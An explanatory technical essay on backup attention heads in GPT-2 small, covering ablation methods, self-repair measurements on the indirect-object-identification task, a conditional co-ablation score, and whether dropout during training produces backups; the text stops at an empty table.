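# Backup attention heads: does dropout training cause them?

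## Attention heads, ablation and dropout

Backup attention heads are components of a language model that contribute more to a task when researchers disable the components that normally do it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered them in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. When they disabled the three heads that supply the right name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train the network to keep backups.

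### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

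Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no meaning on its own. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which in the example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference on sentences of this kind is 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e to the power 3.56 is about 35.

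Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which in GPT-2 encodes the token and its place in the text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Every head and MLP takes the current stream as input and adds its output to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a layer's output remains available to all later layers unless a later component adds its negative. The heads within a layer run in parallel, so a head in layer 10 can react to the loss of a head in layer 9, but not to the loss of another head in layer 10.

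Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head first computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and a head "attends" to the positions where its weights are large. The head then multiplies the stream vector at each position by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum to the stream at its own position:

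output at position i = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> · (x<sub>j</sub> W<sub>OV</sub>)

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the stream at position j, a<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight, and W<sub>OV</sub> is the head's output-value matrix. A separate query-key matrix determines the weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies from there. A head could thus have the right matrix for copying names and still add little to the answer, because it ordinarily attends elsewhere.

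An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An MLP at the end of the sentence can raise or lower the logit of "Mary", but it cannot fetch the name from earlier in the text.

### Why the logits are a sum

To produce logits, the model normalises the final stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Because every component only adds to the stream, the final vector r is a plain sum of the embedding and all the component outputs:

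r = C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + C<sub>3</sub> + …

The normalisation step, LayerNorm, is the one obstacle to splitting up the logits in the same way. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a scale S that measures the spread of the vector's entries, and applies learned weights and a learned offset. Apart from the division, these are all linear operations plus a constant. If researchers hold S at the value it had in the ordinary run, the whole route from stream to logit becomes linear too, and the logit of "Mary" splits into one term for each component:

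logit(Mary) = w·C<sub>1</sub> + w·C<sub>2</sub> + w·C<sub>3</sub> + … + b

The vector w combines the unembedding vector for "Mary" with the fixed normalisation, and b is a constant. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the same decomposition to the logit difference by replacing the vector for "Mary" with the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John". A head with a positive term then raises the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John".

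S actually depends on the whole stream, so removing any component shifts it a little. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this shift alone accounts for some of the apparent compensation.

### Ablation

The sum gives what each component adds in the intact model. To learn what happens without a component, researchers ablate it. They run the model, replace the component's output with one of several substitutes, and let the later layers compute from the altered stream.

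Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero is not a neutral value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they got noisy results when they used zero ablation.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps only what is constant across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used the templates of their test sentences but filled them with three unrelated names. An average over the test sentences themselves would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to find the answer.

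Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The replacement is at least an output that the component really produces, but it also carries information from the other input. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found large differences between replacements, and drew them from 15 alternative prompts to average out those differences.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may not matter much for coarse questions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed whole groups of heads and MLP layers from five recent models both ways, and the resulting losses of accuracy correlated at 0.97. But accuracy only measures whether the right token still comes first, while research on backup heads depends on the size of fairly small changes in logits.

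### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's direct effect is its own term in the sum, w·C, which is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the head and let all later components react. McGrath and colleagues take the names "direct effect" and "total effect" from causal inference, where a variable's direct effect is the effect that remains after resetting every other variable to its original value.

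Wang and colleagues measured direct effects slightly differently, using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on the three-name version of the sentence and froze all the other heads, but let the MLP layers recompute. Their figure for a head's direct effect therefore includes effects that pass through later MLPs.

One would expect an ablation to cost at least as much as the head's direct effect. The head's own term disappears, and later components that used its output should do worse as well. When the logit falls by less than the direct effect, later changes in the network must have made up the rest. Rushing and Nanda define this amount as

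self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect.

In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They ablate the head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. The new output has almost no direct effect on that token, so ΔDE is about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes downstream of the head make up for about 60% of its lost direct effect.

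If nothing downstream reacts, the logit falls by the full 0.5 and self-repair is zero. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components worked worse without the head. If the logit rises after the ablation, self-repair is above 0.5 and the network has overcompensated. For a head that normally lowers the correct logit, the signs reverse and compensation is negative.

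Self-repair is the sum of all later changes, helpful or harmful, so it does not show which components produced it. A value of 0.3 could come from a later head that now adds 0.3 more to "Mary", or from a later component that had been subtracting 0.3 and no longer does. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare each component's direct effect before and after the ablation.

### Dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Each time they presented a training example, they left out each hidden unit with probability 0.5. They argued that without dropout, a unit can become useful only in combination with several specific other units, which they called co-adaptation. When any unit may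 be missing, training favours units that help in many combinations. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors, and dropout together with a limit on the size of the weights cut this to about 130.

With half the units missing in training, a complete network would produce signals about twice as strong as the later layers had adapted to. Hinton and colleagues corrected for this at test time by halving the outgoing weights. Current software makes the correction during training. In PyTorch's *Dropout*, the version in a widely used programming library, each activation becomes zero with probability p, and the software multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). The average then stays where it was:

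p · 0 + (1 − p) · x/(1 − p) = x

With p = 0.1, an activation of 2.0 becomes zero in one pass out of ten and about 2.22 in the others. At test time the function returns its input unchanged. Some texts instead use p for the probability of keeping a unit. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) does this, so its factor is 1/p.

A trained model in ordinary use runs with all its parts. According to the dropout account, backup heads form in response to dropout during training, and an ablation partly recreates those conditions. The resemblance is loose because dropout zeroes random activations and scales up the rest, whereas an ablation removes chosen heads without any rescaling.

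### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. In an IOI sentence, the first clause names two people, the second repeats one of the names as its subject, and the model has to complete the sentence with the other name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

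One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 of its 144 heads. They call these heads a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components responsible for a particular behaviour. Four classes of head matter most for the study of backups. In the labels, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both heads and layers numbered from zero.

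| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token ("to") | second "John" | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
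| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |

The duplicate-token heads work at the second "John", where another group, the induction heads, produces much the same signal by a different route. At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) copy this information into the stream. There it alters the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where those heads attend. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, they found that information about the position of the first "John" had more than twice as much influence as information about the name itself.

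With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the stream. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream vectors of name tokens by each head's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend in the same way but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the penalty in training when the model is confident and wrong.

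The S-inhibition heads sit in layers 7 and 8, before any of the name movers. Disabling the name movers therefore leaves the S-inhibition signal in the residual stream, where heads in later layers can still use it.

IOI has remained a common test case. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies it in models with no MLP layers, where the final stream contains only embeddings and head outputs. All five newer models in Li and Subramani's main experiments, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, solve IOI with 100% accuracy.

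### Origin and mechanism

Wang and colleagues wrote that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism were unclear. The first question is what in training produced heads that can compensate, and the second is what in the trained model makes them contribute more when the usual heads are ablated.

Dropout could explain why backup heads form, but not how they work. Even if the explanation is right, it leaves open which signal in the residual stream a backup head responds to, and whether the head changes where it attends or what it copies. Someone could also trace every weight involved in the response and still not know whether dropout shaped those weights. Testing the origin requires comparing models trained with and without dropout, while researchers can study the mechanism by intervening on parts of a single trained model.

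McGrath and colleagues explain that the origin of protection against ablation is puzzling because ablation never happens to a model in use, so the protection looks like a waste of parameters. They draw on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who separated the question of how a behaviour works from the questions of what it is good for and how it came about. They suggest that a trait with no benefit in use might still have been beneficial during training.

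Learning how backup heads work can change what needs explaining about why they exist. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models they studied repaired themselves by design, but later came to think that some of the repair may be a by-product of other processes. If backup heads respond to ablation as they do because of work they already perform in the intact model, training need not have rewarded the model for having spare heads, and there would be much less for dropout to explain.

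## What happens when GPT-2's name mover heads are removed

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Later researchers repeated the experiment with other prompts and other kinds of ablation, and measured how much of the compensation comes from the backup heads.

### The knockout

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues applied path patching to one head at a time at the last token and measured how much the average logit difference changed. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The logit difference fell sharply when they replaced the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose when they replaced the output of 10.7 or 11.10. The name movers placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

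Most other jobs in the circuit were done by several heads, so there could well have been more name movers. To look for them, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the model without its name movers. Heads that had contributed a little before were now the main contributors. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, now raised it. Some of the new contributors were S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. From the rest, they kept the eight heads whose direct effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name mover heads. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

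They also examined what these heads do in the intact model:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Effect on the names |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | raise "Mary", much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | raise both |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | raises mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | unclear |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as tracking the subjects of clauses and copying them, which here means copying "John", but the appendix reports that it attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Under either description, only four of the eight backup heads look like spare name movers before the knockout.

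The ablation cannot change the output of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because they are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third. They are on the list of backup heads because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, whether or not it had grown. That measured effect can still change when a head's output does not, because later MLPs and the final normalisation act on a different residual stream. Only the six backups in layers 10 and 11 can respond by attending elsewhere or copying something else.

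Wang and colleagues also tested how much each backup contributes when only the heads of their circuit are active. With the three name movers removed, this reduced model had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model. They tested heads 9.0 and 11.9 with the negative name movers removed as well, and each changed the logit difference by only 0.04, or about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

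Heads other than the eight backups also compensate. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) ablated the name movers again and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total increase across all later heads, because they suppressed the right answer less once the name movers were no longer promoting it. The paper also calculated from the model's weights that a name mover's output makes backup heads attend less to the name it has copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more strongly.

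### Why one-at-a-time ablation misses backups

After the knockout, Wang and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a proposed circuit includes everything the model can use. They first considered faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. They measured performance as the average logit difference, and tested a circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone would give no reason to include the backups.

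They explain the problem with a made-up model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, and gives the right answer if at least one of them works. This is the logical operation OR:

| C<sub>1</sub> | C<sub>2</sub> | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | right |
| removed | present | right |
| present | removed | right |
| removed | removed | wrong |

A researcher who ablates one sub-circuit at a time sees only the first three rows. The answer is right in all three, so each sub-circuit appears useless, even though the model fails when both are removed. A researcher who finds C<sub>1</sub> first will see that it performs the task alone and may stop looking.

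Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion they call completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike to the removal of any set of heads K from the circuit, so that the gap

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K. Here C \ K means the circuit without the heads in K, and M \ K means the full model without them. In the OR example, suppose the proposed circuit is C<sub>1</sub> alone and K is the whole of C<sub>1</sub>. The circuit is then empty and fails, while the full model still has C<sub>2</sub> and succeeds. The gap is large, so the circuit is incomplete.

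A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. The simpler circuit without backups failed these tests. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that greatly widened the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. One of these subsets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. They could not interpret most of the others. The large gaps show that the circuit still lacks something the full model can use, even with its eight backups.

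### A score for backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a systematic way to search for backups. A researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method compares the damage from ablating u in the intact model with the damage from ablating u after S has been ablated. Ablating a backup should do more damage in the second case.

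Let z<sub>0</sub> be the intact model's logits for all tokens in the vocabulary, and let the other subscripts show which heads are ablated. The two effects of head u are

δz<sub>u</sub> = z<sub>0</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>

δz<sub>u|S</sub> = z<sub>S</sub> − z<sub>S,u</sub>

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E(δz<sub>u|S</sub>) − E(δz<sub>u</sub>)

The function E calculates the variance of logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averages it over prompts. Shifting every logit equally does not affect E, and changes to very unlikely tokens have little effect. A head scores zero if it matters equally with and without S, including if it never matters. The calculation does not use the right answer, so it can also register effects on tokens other than the two names.

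Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find without removing the primary heads. Their proof uses a small model whose logits are

z = z<sub>base</sub> + [q + (1 − q)·a]·w

where w is a change in the logits that favours the right answer. The number q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not. The number a is the activation of a backup head, which is 1 normally and 0 when ablated. With the primary heads present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a. Without them, the bracket equals a, so the backup alone supplies w.

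Now suppose the model also has an irrelevant head, which has the same activation as the backup head but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, ablating either head changes nothing, and the derivative of the logits with respect to either activation is zero. Any score based only on a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model is therefore the same for both heads. After the primary heads are removed, ablating the backup head removes w, but ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

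The proof applies to fully dormant backups and to scores that consider each head separately. GPT-2 small's backups are easier to find. Gong and colleagues found that, even in the intact model, they attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average. That attention alone separates the backups from other heads very well, as does the correlation between a head's output size and the name movers' output size. Researchers who know what the name movers do can therefore find most of the backups without ablating anything. This would be less surprising if the backups also move names in ordinary text.

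A second result concerns what the score measures. With a single primary head s, the change in u's effect is

δz<sub>u|s</sub> − δz<sub>u</sub> = δz<sub>u,s</sub> − δz<sub>u</sub> − δz<sub>s</sub>

where δz<sub>u,s</sub> is the effect of ablating both. The right-hand side is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, so it is zero if the effects simply add up. With three primary heads, the change also includes interactions among three and four heads. Removing the whole primary set at once captures all of these together, without testing every combination.

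### How well the score finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small with 96 IOI prompts, repeating the test with four random samples of prompts. They zero-ablated the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They compared the ranking with Wang and colleagues' list of backups using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup from the list ranks above a randomly chosen other head. ROC-AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 when all the listed backups rank above all the other heads.

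| Method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of that effect | intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both states compared | 0.941 |

When heads are ranked by their effect in the model without its name movers, heads that always matter also rank highly. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes this advantage. Even then, the top eight heads still include only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 include six.

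This result depends little on the type of ablation. Replacing head outputs with averages, outputs from other positions and prompts, or random noise instead of zeros gave figures between 0.961 and 0.974. Two other sentence templates gave 0.93 and 0.92. All the known backups are in the last three layers, so a score that simply ranked later heads higher would also do well. Conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909 among the heads in those layers alone.

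This test could be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, and the score also depends on removing them. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference list from the intact model alone. They selected heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names, then set aside those with the largest direct contributions as primary heads. The primary heads were exactly the three known name movers. The other five heads contributed weakly, and three of them were on the original list of backups. Conditional co-ablation separated these five from the other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model.

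The best evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage of similar size, comes from a test by Gong and colleagues. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the loss in performance, the size of the change in the logits, and the average layer. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to an average of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359. Removing just one of the true name movers gave 0.94.

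Gong and colleagues also checked whether the result comes from shifts in LayerNorm's scale. They recorded the scales from the intact run and imposed them on the ablated runs. The known backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effect, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. Normalisation therefore contributes to the growth but does not explain why the known backups' effects grow more than those of other heads.

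### How much the backups contribute

The same experiments show where the compensation comes from. Gong and colleagues call the logit difference the IOI margin. Removing the name movers lowered it from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contributions of the heads changed much more:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
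| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| IOI margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The margin also includes small contributions from the embedding and the MLP layers. If nothing else had changed, removing the three name movers would have left a margin of about 0.05. Self-repair is −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the lost direct effect. The eight known backup heads supply about half of this, and the remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, supply the other half.

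Head 10.6 is a typical backup head from the list. In the intact model, it gives 0.29 of its attention to "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stays near zero. Its contribution triples, but the gain of 0.14 is small compared with the 2.52 the model lost, and the compensation is spread over many heads.

Removing the name movers and backups together does much more damage than the separate removals would suggest:

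| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing both groups together causes a drop 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each separately, while for random sets of the same size the joint drop and the sum are about equal. We would expect this from an OR-like arrangement, in which each group matters far more when the other is missing. The model fits that pattern only partly, because it keeps about half of its margin even with all 11 heads removed.

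Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, also found that the effects of removing heads are not additive. Erramilli reproduced the backup behaviour with mean ablation, then tried to predict the damage from removing combinations of name movers, backups and negative name movers. A model that gave each head a fixed effect was off by 0.486 logits on average. Allowing for interactions between the three groups reduced the error to 0.395. But a model with only the interaction between name movers and negative name movers did just as well, so the improvement is no evidence that the backups in particular are responsible.

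To test the backups directly, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups' outputs at the last token to their values in the intact model, which kept the backups from responding to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does support the model's performance. This loss is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contributions had risen. Part of that rise may come from normalisation, which freezing the heads' outputs does not undo, and later heads may compensate for the frozen ones.

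Freezing other sets of eight heads gave these further losses:

| Heads frozen after removing the name movers | Further loss of margin |
|---|---|
| 8 known backups | 0.57 |
| Top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
| 8 heads most correlated with the name movers in output size | 1.97 |
| Top 8 by the best gradient-based estimate | 1.36 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27 |

The gradient-based set contains none of the known backups, but freezing it causes more than twice the loss that freezing all eight known backups does. Many of the heads that respond are evidently missing from Wang and colleagues' list. The loss for random heads varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so even the loss of 0.57 is not far outside what some random sets produce.

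When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' outputs rose steadily, reaching 115% of normal at full removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also measures responses to graded changes and attributes them to opposition already present in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also ran the completeness test with a single choice of K, the name movers. They measured how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's response to losing those heads. For a circuit without backups, the responses differed by 0.47. The difference was 0.30 with the eight known backups and the rest of the documented circuit included, and 0.24 with the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Adding eight random heads did not reduce the difference.

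The score does less well in a stricter comparison. Gong and colleagues removed its top eight heads along with the name movers, then compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the known backups in place of those eight. The two margins differed by 0.99 logits on average. When random heads replaced the top eight, the average difference was 1.24, so removing the heads chosen by the score reproduces the effect of removing the known backups only slightly better than removing random heads does.

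### Why the drops are 5% and 11%

A fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is about 11%, roughly twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Both groups measured the logit difference, but their experiments differed in other ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for each head's output | average over three-name sentences | zeros |
| Sentences | 15 templates, names in both orders | one template, names in one order |
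| Intact logit difference | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Drop in logits | about 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Drop in per cent | 5% | about 11% |

The two drops differ by only 0.1 logits. Part of the gap in percentages comes from the lower starting point, since a drop of 0.18 would already be 7% of 2.57.

The type of ablation probably contributes too. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of a head's output, which mean ablation keeps, so it probably does more damage, though not necessarily in every case.

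The prompts matter because GPT-2 small does better on some IOI sentences than on others. Erramilli found that it preferred the right name 97.7% of the time on eight standard templates, but only 86.7% on eight new ones and 57.8% on the worst of these. The drop also varies somewhat within Gong and colleagues' paper. In the experiment that scaled the name movers down in steps, removing them completely lowered the margin from 2.58 to 2.36, or about 9%. The published figures do not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the prompts and how much from the ablation. In both papers, though, the drop is small compared with what the name movers contribute directly.

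### Other tasks and models

Wang and colleagues' list of backups covers one task in one model, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test their score on other cases. They first looked at name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each group. After removing a group, they froze each remaining head in turn at the output it had in the intact model, and measured that head's repair by how much further performance fell.

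The score correlated positively but weakly with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases. The average rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the name movers it was 0.20. A high score is thus a poor guide to how much an individual head repairs, even for the name movers, whose backups researchers know best.

Gong and colleagues then studied eight models from outside the GPT-2 family: three Pythia models, GPT-Neo-1.3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of IOI, they used random token sequences that each appear twice in a row. Induction heads help a model continue the repetition by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more heads. Removing all 14 did more damage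 in every model than removing the four induction heads and ten random heads. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in the smallest Pythia model to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

This is weaker evidence for backups than the results on GPT-2 small. Removing the chosen heads could do more damage than removing random ones because the chosen heads already help with the task in the intact model. In three of the eight models, removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage, and those heads are by definition not dormant. In three models, removing the next ten strongest induction heads also did more damage than removing the chosen heads. The experiment shows that the score finds important heads in many models, but not that those heads contribute more when others are missing.

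The evidence for compensation is much stronger in GPT-2 small. It appears with both zero and mean ablation and across several sets of prompts, and the known backups stand out when researchers remove the name movers but not when they remove other equally important heads. The compensation is therefore real and specific to the heads removed. Its cause is still unknown, because all these experiments intervene on models after training, and Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause but didn't test it.

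## The case that dropout trains backup heads

After describing the knockout, Wang and colleagues proposed that the compensation "is caused by the use of dropout during training", so that "the model was optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They gave no further argument, but their reasoning was probably that, under dropout, a network gets a lower training loss if it still predicts well with parts missing, so training should favour weights that provide replacements.

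Other researchers found the idea intuitive. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Arora attributed both the existence of backup heads and their ability to take over from other heads to dropout (*All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*). Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replied that "intuitively backup heads should come from dropout". They were discussing GPT-Neo, a model the same size as GPT-2 small that, as Arora recalled, was trained without dropout. GPT-Neo still seemed to have some backup heads, which counts against the hypothesis. Nanda called this "wild", and Arora had not expected it either.

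### Did OpenAI train GPT-2 with dropout?

The hypothesis only works if OpenAI used dropout when it trained GPT-2 small. It very probably did, although the evidence is indirect.

GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that they trained GPT with "residual, embedding, and attention dropouts with a rate of 0.1". Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and wrote that it largely follows GPT. The changes they list concern normalisation, the initial weights, the vocabulary, the context length and the batch size. Dropout is not among them, which suggests that they kept it, but their description of the model gives no rate.

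OpenAI had less reason to use dropout for GPT-2 than for GPT. GPT was trained on its collection of books 100 times over, so overfitting was a risk. The GPT-2 models all underfitted their 40 GB of web text, and their predictions on new text were still improving with more training.

Two later sources give the rate as 0.1, though neither refers to a record of the training run. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, sets all three kinds of dropout to 0.1 by default and describes the defaults as similar to the released model's configuration. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) also gives 0.1, citing the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI's published code can't confirm or rule out this rate because, as a user noted in a discussion on Hugging Face, it contains no dropout but also leaves out the training code. The calculations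 below assume 0.1, the best available estimate.

### What dropout does to a name mover

The three kinds of dropout affect a name mover very differently:

| Kind | What becomes zero | Effect on a name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | single attention weights, separately for each head and each pair of positions | can cut the head's link to "Mary" |
| Residual | single entries of the vector that an attention or MLP layer adds to the stream | slightly distorts the output of all heads in the layer |
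| Embedding | single entries of the vectors that enter the first layer | slightly distorts the information about each token |

None of these kinds of dropout removes a whole head. Residual dropout looks closest to doing so because it acts on the attention layer's output, but it zeroes only about a tenth of that output's 768 entries. If every entry contributed equally to the logit of "Mary", the head's contribution would typically vary by only about 1.2%. The real variation is larger because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, but it is still unlike losing the head.

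Residual dropout also does little to encourage spare heads within a layer. It acts after the layer has added up the outputs of its 12 heads, so all of them lose the same entries. Two heads in layer 9 that write the same name in the same direction therefore protect against this loss no better than one. A copy in another layer would help, since each layer loses a different random set of entries.

Attention dropout can do much more damage. At the last token, a name mover gives "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. If dropout sets this weight to zero, the head's output loses the term for "Mary", and with it most of the information about the name. The other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.9, so their total rises from 0.41 to about 0.46, but they mostly belong to tokens that carry little information about "Mary".

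Dropout would remove the head's entire output at the last token only if it dropped all 14 of the head's attention weights there, one for each token in the example sentence. The probability of that is 0.1 to the power 14, or one in 100 trillion. But in one pass out of ten, dropout removes the part of a name mover's output that matters most for the answer.

Dropout draws the weights to remove independently for each head. The probability that at least one of the three name movers loses its link to "Mary" is

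1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or 27%. The probability that all three lose it at once, which is the situation closest to Wang and colleagues' knockout, is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

How much each case matters for training depends on how often it occurs and how much it raises the loss. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token. If only the two names are possible answers and the logit difference is m, that loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the three name movers contributed about 0.84 each to a logit difference of 2.57. The table below is a rough estimate from these figures, not a published result. It assumes that a name mover contributes nothing once it loses its link, that no other head compensates, and that the surviving weights do not grow.

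| Name movers without their link | Probability | Logit difference | Loss | Share of the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
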